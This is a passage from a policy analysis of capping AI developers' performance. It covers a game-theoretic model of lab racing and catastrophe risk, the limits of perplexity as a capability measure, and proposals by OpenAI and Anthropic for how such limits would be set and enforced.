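The main argument for letting a cap rise is that society can miss out on large benefits if the cap is fixed. An earlier example was a society that values performance as much as the developer does but has a k of 5. At S = 8, its expected value is 5.5 with the cap of 3 and 5.0 with no rule, so the cap helps. At S = 16, its expected value is 6.6 with the cap and 7.8 without it, because the developer could now provide much more performance at the same risk. The best cap for this society would be 3 at S = 8 and 11 at S = 16.

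This argument depends heavily on how much society has to lose. If k is 50, society's expected value at S = 16 is 44 with the cap of 3 and 25 with no rule, while having no AI is worth 50. Such a society should wait for much better safety methods before allowing any deployment. The model also assumes performance can keep growing, which makes the forgone benefits larger than they would be near a performance limit.

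Gan's model supports loosening a rule somewhat as safety improves. If safety research becomes twice as productive, labs under a common rule raise their research share from 0.06% to about 2%, and the probability of catastrophe still falls from 5.8% to 3.5%. They use part of the improvement to go faster because waiting has drawbacks. A speed limit also moves computing power from research to customers, so people could get more use from existing models while they wait for better ones.

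Allowing developers to expand can also encourage safety work. A developer that bears none of the harm gains nothing from safer methods under a fixed cap, but under the 90% requirement it can double its performance by doubling S. Anthropic pushed to finish its cyber safeguards before releasing Fable 5, which fits this reasoning. A developer that would suffer from a catastrophe has some reason to do safety work even under a fixed cap, because it makes survival more likely.

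A cap also needs a good measure of performance. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity also doesn't measure how widely a company deploys a model or what tools it provides, so performance could grow a lot while the measured figure stayed under the cap.

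Any cap is weaker if it doesn't bind every rival, and in Gan's model the unbound rivals may even speed up when one lab slows slightly. With three labs, the others slow down in response only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. With four labs, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. If the capped lab was the most careful one, the world could be less safe with a rival in the lead.

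OpenAI's proposal does not specify how the limits would be enforced. Hours before it appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for federal law, saying that nothing else would ensure widespread compliance. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, internal use and release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of one that was too dangerous. Independent experts with the same access as employees would check compliance from inside the company. That would make it harder for a company to justify more capability with safety improvements that only it had measured. But a federal law would not bind developers in other countries.
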